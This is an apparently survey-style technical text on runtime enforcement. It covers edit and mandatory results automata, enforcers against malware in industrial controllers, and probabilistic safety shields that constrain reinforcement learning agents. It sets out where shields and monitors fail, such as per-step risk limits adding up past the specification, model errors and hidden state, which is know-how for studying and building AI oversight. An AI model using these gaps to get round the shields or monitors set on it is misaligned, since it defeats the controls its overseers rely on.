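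They proposed mandatory results automata, which make the opposite assumption that the program waits for a result after every action. The enforcer sits between the program and the system, receiving actions from the program and results from the system. After each event it receives, it must output exactly one event, either an action for the system or a result for the program. Formally, its transition function takes a state and an input event and returns a new state and an output event.

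In one of their examples, an automaton hides certain files from a program. It has two states, which record whether a directory listing is in progress. When the program issues a command to list a directory, the automaton passes it to the system and changes state. The system returns "foo.txt, .hidden", the automaton removes the hidden file, and the program receives only "foo.txt". In a second example, the automaton asks the user before the computer shuts down. When the program issues "shutdown", the automaton instead sends the system a command to open a confirmation window. If the user clicks OK, the automaton issues the shutdown, and if the user cancels, it returns an empty result to the program.

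Mandatory results automata can do more than truncation automata because they can transform both actions and results, but they are weaker than edit automata because they cannot postpone a decision until they have seen more of the program's behaviour. Ligatti and Reddy regard unlimited postponement as unrealistic in most systems. They deliberately make the conservative assumption that a program waits for every result, although real programs wait for only some. An intermediate model would require knowing when the program is waiting and for which action, which might mean analysing its code in advance.

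### Correct enforcers can repair the same trace differently

Neither soundness nor transparency determines which valid output should replace an invalid input. Nataliia Bielova and Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento discovered this gap when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that the market automaton drawn by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker enforces the market rule. They used the theorem from the same paper but could not complete the proof. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) traces the failure to a difference between the automaton in the drawing and the one constructed in the theorem's proof.

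The drawn automaton issues a warning when a customer breaks the rule. The constructed automaton only withholds actions and releases them later, so it can never issue a warning that the program did not itself produce. Bielova and Massacci wrote the market rule down formally, since the original paper gave it only in English, and ran both automata on the same inputs:

| Input | Drawn automaton | Automaton from the proof |
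|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | warn | nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, warn | nothing |

The first input is valid, and its two outputs are equivalent because the order of paying and taking doesn't matter. The other inputs are invalid, and for each of them the two outputs have almost nothing in common. On their reading of the English text, the output for the third input should have been "warn, browse, pay(2), take(2)", which neither automaton produces. The correct output for the fourth input is unclear because the English text doesn't specify whether a second payment may arrive before the apples for the first have been taken.

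Bielova and Massacci then classified edit automata by how they treat invalid traces. A general edit automaton may output something unrelated to the input, as long as the output is valid. "Late" automata always output some beginning of the input. "All-or-nothing" automata are late automata that, at each step, either release everything they hold or suppress the current action. The automata from the proof are the narrowest kind, because they always output the longest valid beginning of the input. For an arbitrary specification, the proof establishes only that an automaton of this narrowest kind exists.

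That kind of automaton can do serious damage after a small mistake. Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti give the example of a hospital that dispenses drugs under a formal procedure. If one doctor leaves out a required entry, a standard enforcer would block every later request by any doctor for any drug, and it would still count as sound and transparent.

Taleb and colleagues describe a program that opens and closes many files correctly but leaves the last one open, violating a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed. The obvious repairs are to close the last file or to remove the actions that involve it. But an enforcer that deleted the correctly handled files, or replaced the whole trace with actions the program never issued, would still be correct under the standard definition.

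### Predictability and choosing between repairs

In *Predictability of Enforcement*, Bielova and Massacci (2011) propose a third requirement, predictability. An enforcer is predictable if, whenever its input is close to a valid trace, its output is also close to that trace. The idea comes from continuity in calculus, where a small change in x may cause only a small change in f(x). If d measures the distance between traces and E(σ) is the enforcer's output for σ, then for a valid trace τ, d(E(σ), τ) must be small whenever d(σ, τ) is small. Strict transparency covers only the case σ = τ.

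In the market example, a valid trace might contain 100 purchases of one apple each, 200 actions in all. Removing the payment from the second purchase produces a trace one step away by edit distance. The enforcer that outputs the longest valid beginning emits only the first purchase, which is 198 steps from the original trace. An enforcer that drops the unpaid apple and continues emits 99 complete purchases, two steps from the original. Both enforcers are sound and transparent, but the requirement excludes the first because it makes a large correction for a small error. This result depends on the choice of distance, and edit distance counts a missing warning and a missing dose of medicine as equally serious.

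Ligatti and Reddy close the gap differently, by letting the specification refer to the enforcer's inputs as well as its outputs. The specification for hidden files can then require a listing L to be followed by the filtered version of L and nothing else. This removes the need for a separate transparency condition, but whoever writes the specification has to work out each repair in advance.

Taleb and colleagues instead compute the repair while the system runs. Their enforcer has three stages:

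1. The first stage takes the trace and generates every modified version that the enforcer is allowed to produce.
2. The second stage removes the versions that violate the specification.
3. The third stage ranks the remaining versions by a separate criterion and outputs the best one.

One example is the rule that a program which has read a secret file may send a message only after it has made a log entry. Suppose the program reads the file and sends a message without logging. The enforcer could stop the program before the message, drop the message, drop the read, or insert the missing log entry. All of these satisfy the rule. If the options are ranked by how many of the program's own actions they keep, inserting the log entry is best, since it keeps both the read and the message. If the ranking penalises inserted actions heavily, dropping the read or the message is better.

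This design separates the specification, the permitted changes and the preferences, so that an engineer can alter one without redesigning the others. Drábik and colleagues had earlier assigned a fixed penalty to each action of the enforcer and looked for the repair with the lowest penalty. Taleb and colleagues consider fixed penalties too rigid, because the value of a repair can depend on its context. They implemented their pipeline in BeepBeep, an event-stream processing library, and report that it can select repairs at run time without a hand-built enforcement automaton.

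Generating all candidates can take a lot of computation. If an enforcer can keep or drop each of ten buffered actions, the first stage has to generate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and each further action doubles the number. The quality of the repair also depends entirely on the ranking. The second stage is formally guaranteed to produce a valid output, but engineers have to judge for themselves whether a lost message is worse than an invented log entry.

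### Enforcers for compromised industrial controllers

In factories and waterworks, an omitted action can be as dangerous as a forbidden one. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. In each scan cycle, it reads the sensors, computes commands and sends them to the equipment. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, reprogrammed such controllers. Lanotte and colleagues point out that anyone with network or USB access to a controller can typically alter its code.

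In the assumed threat model, malware is already inside one or more controllers. It can forge or drop commands to the equipment, falsify sensor readings after they reach the controller, and tamper with messages between controllers. Malware in different controllers can cooperate. The enforcer therefore runs on a separate device at the controller's network interface, with no internet or USB access, and nobody may reconfigure it during operation.

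Lanotte and colleagues argue that using an enforcer does more than move the security problem from the controller to the enforcer, because the enforcer has a much smaller job. The controller does all the work of running the plant, so it needs outside connections and software updates. The enforcer needs neither, because it only checks a fixed property based on the plant's physics. This argument depends on the property staying correct, and a change to the plant could make it wrong.

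An engineer writes the property as a regular expression over sensor readings, commands, messages, clock ticks and a signal that marks the end of each scan cycle. The expressions belong to the class that finite-state edit automata can enforce. An algorithm takes the expression and the list of observable actions, and generates the edit automaton. The automaton acts on the controller through three rules:

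- Allow: the controller's action passes, and both the controller and the automaton move on.
- Suppress: the controller moves on, but its action has no visible effect.
- Insert: the automaton emits an action of its own before the one the controller wants to perform, and the controller waits.

Suppose the property requires the command "pump off" in every cycle when the water level is high. A controller infected with malware reads the high level and sends "pump on", which the enforcer suppresses. If the controller then reaches the end of its cycle, the enforcer can insert "pump off" before it lets the end signal through, because suppression alone could leave the pump running.

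The insertion depends on the end signal, which Lanotte and colleagues treat as a signal of the system and assume malware can neither forge nor drop. They also assume that a controller finishes its work in less than half of the maximum time allowed for a cycle, which leaves the enforcer time to act. Their model excludes malware that shuts the controller down by deliberately overrunning the limit. It also excludes attackers who falsify readings inside the sensors or on the way to the enforcer, because the enforcer would then apply the correct rule to a false water level.

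Under these assumptions, they establish that the enforcer is sound and transparent, along with guarantees that matter for a machine in continuous operation. The enforcer introduces neither deadlocks, in which it and the controller are both stuck, nor endless internal activity without visible output, and it does not make a predictable controller unpredictable. If a compromised controller fails to act correctly, the enforcer can emit correct actions on its own. The method also extends to networks of controllers, each with its own enforcer.

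Lanotte and colleagues tested the enforcers on a model of an industrial water treatment system. They simulated the plant in Simulink, ran the controllers on Raspberry Pi computers and put the enforcers on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure. They then infected the controllers with five pieces of malware, each with a different goal. The tests show that the generated automata can run on separate hardware beside working controllers. Five attacks on one simulated plant give less evidence of how the enforcers would handle attacks that break the assumptions, such as tampering with the sensors.

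### Combining several enforcers

In the water system, each controller has one enforcer. Connecting several enforcers to the same stream of actions is harder. Halting enforcers still combine easily because each outputs its input only up to some point, and a trace that satisfies a safety property still satisfies it when cut short. One halting enforcer therefore cannot violate a safety property that another has enforced, but an enforcer that inserts or drops actions in the middle of a trace can.

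Sometimes specifications conflict. Ligatti and Reddy imagine one policy that requires a program to open a file f as its first action, and another that requires it to open a different file f′ first. An enforcer can satisfy either policy alone, but not both.

Enforcers can also fail to combine when the specifications are compatible. Suppose policy A requires a log entry directly before every message, and enforcer A inserts the entry if it is missing. Policy B forbids log entries after the program has read a secret file, because other users can read the log, and enforcer B drops such entries. The program now reads the secret file and sends a message:

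| Order of the enforcers | After the first enforcer | Final output | Violated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | read, log, send | read, send | A |
| B, then A | read, send | read, log, send | B |

Each enforcer is sound for its own policy, but the combination is unsound in either order. A single enforcer designed for both policies could drop the message, leaving "read", a trace that satisfies both A and B. The usual remedy is to combine the specifications first and derive one enforcer from the result. With this remedy, the second stage in the design by Taleb and colleagues checks every candidate against both policies before the third stage picks one.

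## Working out which actions are still safe

The enforcers described so far intervene when the next action would break the specification. With a physical system, such as the door with the slow bolt, that is often too late. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 100 metres to stop. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road 60 metres ahead, the car will still have 50 metres of clear road half a second later. An enforcer that checks only that half-second finds no violation and lets the car drive on, even though braking can no longer prevent the collision.

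In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues note that most runtime monitoring checks only the trace and does not account for what the environment could do next. To intervene in time, an enforcer needs a model of the environment and an analysis of which states in that model still leave a way to avoid a violation.

### A game against the environment

The usual method treats the system and its environment as two players in a safety game. In each turn the system picks an action and the environment picks a response, and these determine the next state. The system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. A strategy that wins against every possible response also works against the responses that actually occur, so the method can treat wind and traffic as opponents even though they aren't.

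Some specifications depend on past events, such as "every request must receive an answer within five time units". For these, the designer turns the specification into an automaton and combines it with the model, so that each state of the game also records how long a request has been waiting. Violating the specification then means reaching an unsafe state, so the same method applies.

States outside the safe region are dangerous, because the environment can force a violation from them. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards from the unsafe ones:

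- D₀ contains the unsafe states.
- Dᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Dᵢ, plus every state in which each available action has at least one response that leads into Dᵢ.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new state, and the states outside the final set form the safe region. Its running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

Once the safe region is known, the enforcer only has to look one step ahead. It allows an action if every possible response from the environment leads to a state inside the region. From that state there is always another such action, so the system can stay in the region indefinitely. The enforcer in the car failed because it checked whether the next state was a collision, when it should have checked whether that state was inside the safe region. Masks and shields can both use the list of allowed actions.

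This idea predates its use with learning agents. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied a supervisor that keeps a process within a specification by disabling some of its events. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues describe enforcement for learning agents as an instance of supervisory control theory, with the enforcer as the high-level controller and the agent as the lower-level one.

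### The drone grid

The same article illustrates the algorithm with a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells, numbered from west to east and lettered from south to north. The drone must not hit a building, but a southwest wind can divert its moves to the northeast. If the drone flies north from cell 3A, it arrives in 3B or, if the wind diverts it, in 4B. If it flies east from 3A, it arrives in 4A or 4B.

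The table gives a worked example for a small version of this grid. Buildings occupy cells 5A to 5D, all other cells are open, and the drone can fly only north or east.

| Round | Cells added | Why every action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | East leads into a building, and the wind can divert a northward move into one |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Either move can end in a cell from round 1 |
| 3 | 2A | Either move can end in a cell from round 2 |
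| 4 | none | The algorithm stops |

Cell 4D is next to a building but is not dangerous, because flying north takes the drone past the buildings with or without the wind. Cell 2A is dangerous even though it is three columns away from the buildings. If the drone flies north from 2A and the wind diverts every move, it passes through 3B and 4C and hits the building in 5D.

The result also determines which actions are safe elsewhere. From 1A, flying north leads to 1B or 2B, which are both in the safe region. Flying east could lead to 2A, which is outside it, so the enforcer forbids flying east even though the nearest building is four columns away. An enforcer that checked only the next step would not forbid any action until the drone was in column 4, and in 4A, 4B or 4C every action could lead to a crash.

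### Allowing a small risk

The game treats a gust that occurs every minute the same as one that occurs once a century. If a failure such as a broken sensor is always possible, the safe region may be empty. Designers can then replace the adversarial environment with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after it, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a limit ε. "Lowest achievable" means that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then

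- xₕ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,
- x₀(s) = 0 for every other state, and
- xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′) for every other state if h > 0, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The enforcer allows action a in state s if Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ ε. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and h.

Suppose the wind diverts each move of the drone with probability 0.1. With a horizon of four steps, the recursion gives these risks for three of the dangerous cells:

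| Cell | Risk if it flies north | Risk if it flies east | Allowed if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0.001 | 0.026 | north, east |
| 3B | 0.01 | 0.181 | north |
| 4C | 0.1 | 1 | none |

The game classified cell 2A as lost, but a drone that flies north from there crashes only if the wind diverts it three moves in a row, which happens once in a thousand attempts. Cell 4C remains a problem because even the better action exceeds the limit. For these states, the designer has to define a fallback, such as landing, or let the enforcer allow only the safest action.

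A relative limit always leaves at least one permitted action. In the version that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adapts from earlier work by Jansen and colleagues, an action is allowed if its probability of avoiding harm is at least λ times the best achievable probability. The best action always passes, but the limit doesn't cap the risk itself. If the best action avoids harm with probability 0.5, a λ of 0.9 also allows an action that avoids it with probability 0.45.

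The enforcer needs the horizon h because, over unlimited time, even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain if it can occur at every step. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the battery life or the duration of a safety procedure. A horizon that is too short can make the enforcer useless. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents behind masks with different horizons and a risk limit of 5%. In their "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping at each step. In their "gravity" environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table gives the share of episodes (complete runs of the task)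 in which the trained agent ended up in an unsafe state.

| Horizon | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Average reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the crossroads agent took the risky road as often as an agent without a mask. In the gravity environment, longer horizons made the agent safer, but it lost most of its reward. The horizon made little difference to safety in the other three environments.

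### How permitted risks add up

The limit ε applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification requires that the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps be at most 0.1. The agent meets this requirement if it takes B at most once.

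Suppose the agent considers B at the first step. If it takes only A afterwards, the total risk is 0.1, so the enforcer allows B. If the agent is still in a good state at the second step, the same calculation gives 0.1, and the enforcer allows B again. An agent that takes B at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, even though each decision passed the test.

The article discusses three ways to design the enforcer:

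| Design | When it allows B | Highest total risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider only future risk | At every step | 34% | The run as a whole may break the specification |
| Count risks already taken | Once | 10% | Conservative and hard to compute |
| Forbid B | Never | 0% | In other models, may forbid every action even though safe behaviour exists |

Könighofer and colleagues prefer to consider only future risk. They argue that an enforcer which counts past risks restricts the agent for dangers it has already escaped. A drone that has survived one risky manoeuvre is in no more danger during the next than a drone that has never attempted one.

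But the specification limits the risk as seen from the start of the run. If 1,000 drones each take B four times, about 344 of them will crash, whereas the specification allows for about 100. The difference matters most for an agent that gets more reward from B than from A, because it has a reason to take B whenever it can. But the 34% is a worst case, and an agent that rarely chooses B may stay below 10% without further restriction.

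### Guarantees for the whole run

Two recent approaches limit the total risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) first prove that if the specification permits some risk, no shield can guarantee safety in every model without sometimes interfering with an agent that is already safe. A shield for absolute safety can avoid such interference.

The proof uses a small example. Chance sends the agent to one of two states, left or right, with equal probability. In each state, the agent can choose a harmless action or a reckless one that certainly leads to a bad state. An agent is safe if its total risk is at most 0.5. An agent that is reckless on only one side has a risk of 0.5 and is therefore safe, while an agent that is reckless on both sides has a risk of 1. When an agent chooses the reckless action on the left, the shield has no information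 about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right, which interferes with the safe agent that is reckless only there. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the safe agent that is reckless only on the left.

Any shield must therefore make an assumption about the paths the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each risk by the probability of getting that far. In the four-step chain, the first B adds 0.1, which reaches the limit. A second B one step later would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. In the two-state example, however, the shield permits the reckless action on both sides, because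 each adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it does not guarantee that an agent stays within the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths and guarantees that the risk stays within the limit. In the four-step chain, it permits B only at the last step, after the agent has taken A three times. Until then, the agent has not ruled out enough of the possible risk. In the experiments, this shield was as restrictive as one that permits no avoidable risk.

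Heck and colleagues also construct less restrictive shields that still guarantee the agent stays within the limit. Such a shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through the choices an agent made in earlier runs and adds each one to the permitted set if an agent making the worst choices in the enlarged set would still stay within the limit. In the two-state example, it would permit recklessness on whichever side came up first in the data and block it on the other. An unimportant choice that appears early in the data can therefore exclude a useful one that appears later.

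The shield can also learn new choices while it is in use, but it may update only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it could permit the reckless action on whichever side the run took, left or right. Each decision would look safe by itself, but the total risk would be 1.

In the smaller of two simulated drone-delivery tasks, the researchers compared enforcers for an agent that had learned to ignore safety. The total risk had to stay below 20%.

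| Enforcer | Choices it permitted | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permits only the safest actions | 20.7% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on each decision's added risk | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built during use | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from recorded runs | 65.6% | 20.0% |

The fixed limit sometimes did better. In the larger delivery task, with the same kind of agent and the same overall limit, it permitted 91.5% of the choices at a total risk of 13.9%, while the shield built during use permitted 73.3%. The fixed limit's design did not guarantee that result, though, and in a power-management task it let the same kind of agent reach a risk of 47.9% when the limit was 1%. The new shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, and the version built during use answered between 700 and 1,800 queries per second. They all require a complete model of the environment.

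Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need to guess by making the agent commit to a plan. Each state carries a risk budget q, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. When the agent acts, it must also choose the budget for every state that could come next. The mask permits only choices that meet two conditions:

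- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No state receives a budget below the lowest risk that is achievable from it.

In the four-step chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the bad state must receive a budget of 1, because a violation is then certain. The average budget is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′, where q′ is the budget for the other outcome. This stays within 0.1 only if q′ = 0, so the agent cannot take B again. In the two-state example, the agent must divide its budget before chance decides the side. It can assign a budget of 1 to either side and 0 to the other, so it can be reckless on one side but not both.

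Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this mask keeps the total risk within the limit during and after training, and that it does not exclude the best safe behaviour if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly. The method requires the agent to learn in a larger space of states and actions, and the designer to know the probabilities of every event that affects safety. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. To keep the model that small, the researchers left out the coins, which do not affect whether a ghost catches the player.

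### When part of the state is hidden

The methods so far assume that the current state is known, but a robot's sensors may not show, for example, whether somebody is standing behind a closed door. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a mask that tracks the set of states the system could be in. After each action and observation, the mask computes which states could have followed from the previous set and removes those that do not fit the observation. It permits an action only if every set that could result still leaves a safe way to continue.

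For example, switching on a light is usually harmless but can cause an explosion if gas is leaking. If any possible state includes a gas leak, the mask forbids switching on the light. This holds however unlikely the leak is, because the method uses only the list of possible transitions and no probabilities.

The method tolerates some errors in the model. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the guarantee holds as long as the model contains every transition that can really occur. Extra transitions may make the mask stricter than necessary, but only a missing transition can make it unsafe, because the mask may then leave the true state out of the set of possible states it tracks. Carr and colleagues also consider specifications that require the agent to reach a goal, and for these the model must contain exactly the real transitions.

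The mask may have to consider a very large number of sets of states. A system with 20 states has over a million possible sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as a limitation and divides the task among smaller enforcers, which keep the sets at a manageable size.

### When observations arrive late

A delay between sensing and acting also hides the current state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for systems whose observations may be up to a fixed number of steps old. Such a shield has data on an earlier state and the system's actions since then, but not on how the environment has responded. It must choose an action that is safe for every possible response.

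In principle, the calculation can grow exponentially with the delay. The researchers reduce the work by solving the game without a delay first and then increasing the delay one step at a time. If the system cannot stay safe when it starts from a given state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm removes that state before the next round.

The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield controls only one of them. The model advances in half-second steps. It overestimates how fast cars accelerate and underestimates how well they brake, so its errors make the shield more cautious.

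With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier. It also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it guarded against the other car's worst possible behaviour, which often did not occur. The tests produced no collisions, but in a second scenario, which involved pedestrians, the car occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

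### When the model is learned or wrong

Engineers often know what can happen in an environment but not how likely it is. Brorholt and colleagues designed their mask for this situation. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and recalculates the mask from these estimates, by default after every 1,000 episodes.

Since the estimates are uncertain, the method can give each probability as an interval. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust mask uses the upper end and forbids the action, while an optimistic mask uses the lower end and permits it. The robust mask is more cautious, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the mask in 5% of its steps and choose at random among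 all actions, which gives up any strict safety guarantee during training.

In most of their environments, the agent with the robust mask committed about as many violations during training as one whose mask used the true probabilities. But the robust mask did not always produce the safer agent. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often. The intervals there became narrow, which made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives, so the mask kept the agent on it. The trained agent was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the limit was 5%. The mask could exceed the limit because in most episodes it found no action that met the limit and fell back on the safest ones.

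Other methods learn to estimate the risk directly, without a model of the environment's dynamics. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a neural network estimates that risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing method that checks only one or a few steps ahead, and trains an estimator to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance. This is evidence that learned estimates can help an enforcer look further ahead, but an enforcer that relies on them can make mistakes wherever the estimates are wrong.

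A hand-made model can be wrong too. Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 article that every guarantee is relative to the model. If the model classifies a harmful state as harmless, the enforcer will let the system enter it. Even a perfect calculation won't help if a camera mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, because the enforcer then starts from the wrong state.

Some errors in the model show up during operation. The 2022 survey describes a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares the environment's behaviour with the model. While the two agree, the learner may take only actions formally proved safe. Once they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may also choose other actions. The designers can reward it for returning to states that the model covers, which makes harm less likely but does not rule it out.

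### Computing the answer in time

State explosion limits the backward algorithm just as it limits model checking. The CARLA model describes each car at the intersection by one of 51 distances and one of 21 speeds, giving 1,071 combinations. Two cars have 1,071² combinations, or about 1.1 million, three would have 1.2 billion, and four would have 1.3 trillion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more.

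Designers can reduce the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. The drone's model, for instance, does not need the temperature or the package's destination. Designers can also limit the horizon. According to the 2022 survey, Giacobbe and colleagues did this for 31 Atari games, for which they wrote 43 safety properties.

Systems with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states, and for many of them no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer. Engineers then either round the values to a grid, as in the CARLA tests, or accept a stricter enforcer. A stricter enforcer can be based, for example, on a control barrier function, a formula that defines a set of states the system must not leave.

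An enforcer can also do the calculation while the system runs. The 2022 survey describes a method that uses the time between the agent's decisions. While a drone flies along a corridor towards the next junction, the enforcer models only the next few steps from each situation the drone could be in when it arrives. By then, the enforcer should have worked out which directions are safe. It never has to analyse or store the rest of the environment, and it can account for unforeseen changes.

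This method gives no upper limit on how long the calculation may take. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it for agents that do not have to decide at every step and that can stop and wait without causing harm. A warehouse robot can pause at a junction until the calculation finishes, but a car in moving traffic usually cannot.

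## Shields that correct an output in the same time step

A digital circuit produces an output at every tick of its clock, so an enforcer attached to it can only overwrite output values within the same tick. It cannot halt, delay, insert or delete steps. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed an enforcer for these conditions and called it a shield.

These shields were meant for complex hardware, including components that a manufacturer buys from another company without the source code. Engineers may have good reason to trust such a design and still want certainty about a few critical properties. An algorithm generates the shield from those properties alone, so the same shield works for every version of the design. A certification authority could also examine the shield instead of the much larger circuit.

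Besides being sound, the shield has to interfere as little as possible, because the critical properties describe only a small part of what the design does.

### The traffic light

The main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller receives a signal p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, and sets a red or green light for each road. The output "gr" means green for the highway and red for the farm road. A real controller might also respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and neighbouring lights, which would make it hard to verify. The shield has to enforce only three properties:

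1. The output is never gg.
2. If p = 1, the output is rr.
3. The output never changes from gr to rg, or from rg to gr, without passing through rr.

Properties 1 and 2 apply to each tick separately, so a truth table is enough to enforce them.

| p | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rr | rr |
| 0 | rg | rg |
| 0 | gr | gr |
| 0 | gg | gr |
| 1 | rr | rr |
| 1 | rg, gr or gg | rr |

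In the fourth row, rg or rr would also satisfy both properties. If 1 stands for green, h for the highway light and f for the farm road light, the table corresponds to the formulas h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. The resulting circuit has three logic gates and no memory.

Property 3 compares each output with the previous one, so the shield needs memory. An automaton for all three properties has states H for a green highway light, F for a green farm road light, and B for two red lights, plus an error state. The table gives the next state for each output.

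| State | rr | gr with p = 0 | rg with p = 0 | gg, or any green light with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B | H | error | error |
| B | B | H | F | error |
| F | B | error | F | error |

### After a forbidden "green, green"

Suppose the automaton is in state F, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller outputs gg. The shield can replace this with rg or rr. But the controller continues its own program regardless of the correction, and its next output may be gr. If the correct output was rg, the automaton should still be in F, and gr is a second violation. If the correct output was rr, the automaton should be in B, and gr is allowed. The shield cannot determine which of the two was correct.

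Bloem and colleagues resolve this by tracking every state that a correct output could have led to, an approach they call "innocent until proved guilty". After the gg, the shield monitors from both F and B. If gr follows, only B permits it, so the shield drops F and moves to H. The shield counts a new violation only if none of the tracked states permits the output. For example, both F and B forbid rg with p = 1. After that violation the shield tracks only B, because the only correct output with p = 1 is rr, which leads to B from every state.

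Tracking the possibilities determines what counts as a violation, but the shield must still choose a replacement for gg. The table compares the two possible replacements when the controller switches to gr at the next tick.

| Tick | Controller | Shield that replaces gg with rg | Shield that replaces gg with rr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rg | rg | rg |
| 2 | gg | **rg** | **rr** |
| 3 | gr | **rr** | gr |
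| 4 | gr | gr | gr |

Replacing gg with rg forces a second correction at tick 3, because the lights may not change directly from rg to gr. Replacing gg with rr avoids the second correction, because either road may turn green after rr.

### k-stabilizing shields

A k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most k consecutive ticks, starting with the tick of the violation. In the table, the shield that uses rr needs k = 1, and the one that uses rg needs k = 2.

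A violation here means that the controller's output leaves the safe region, and the shield may not intervene any earlier. Bloem and colleagues prove that a shield meeting their definition of minimal interference never deviates from the controller's output while the controller could still avoid a violation.

If the controller commits a second violation before the k ticks are over, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but with no limit on its deviations. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters this mode, because each recovery ends before the next tick. Bloem and colleagues justify the fail-safe mode by assuming that violations are rare. They also describe a variant for larger k that restarts the count after a second violation.

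### Building the shield in five steps

The construction turns the specification into a safety game. The environment chooses the inputs and the controller's outputs, including the wrong ones, and the shield chooses the corrected outputs.

1. Build a violation monitor. The algorithm computes the safe region of the specification's automaton and then creates a new automaton whose states are sets of the old ones, such as {F, B}. It adds a counter that starts at k after each violation and counts down to 0, and a fail-safe state.
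2. Build a validity monitor. Engineers may already have proved some properties of the design. This monitor records whether those properties hold. If one of them fails after all, the shield may do anything, which gives the algorithm more freedom to find a small shield.
3. Build a deviation monitor. It has two states, which record whether the shield's last output differed from the controller's.
4. Combine the three monitors with an automaton that checks the shield's own output against the full specification. As long as the proved properties hold, the shield loses the game if its output breaks the specification or if it deviates while the counter is at 0.
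5. Solve the game. A winning strategy is the shield. If none exists, the algorithm increases k by 1 and tries again, starting from k = 1.

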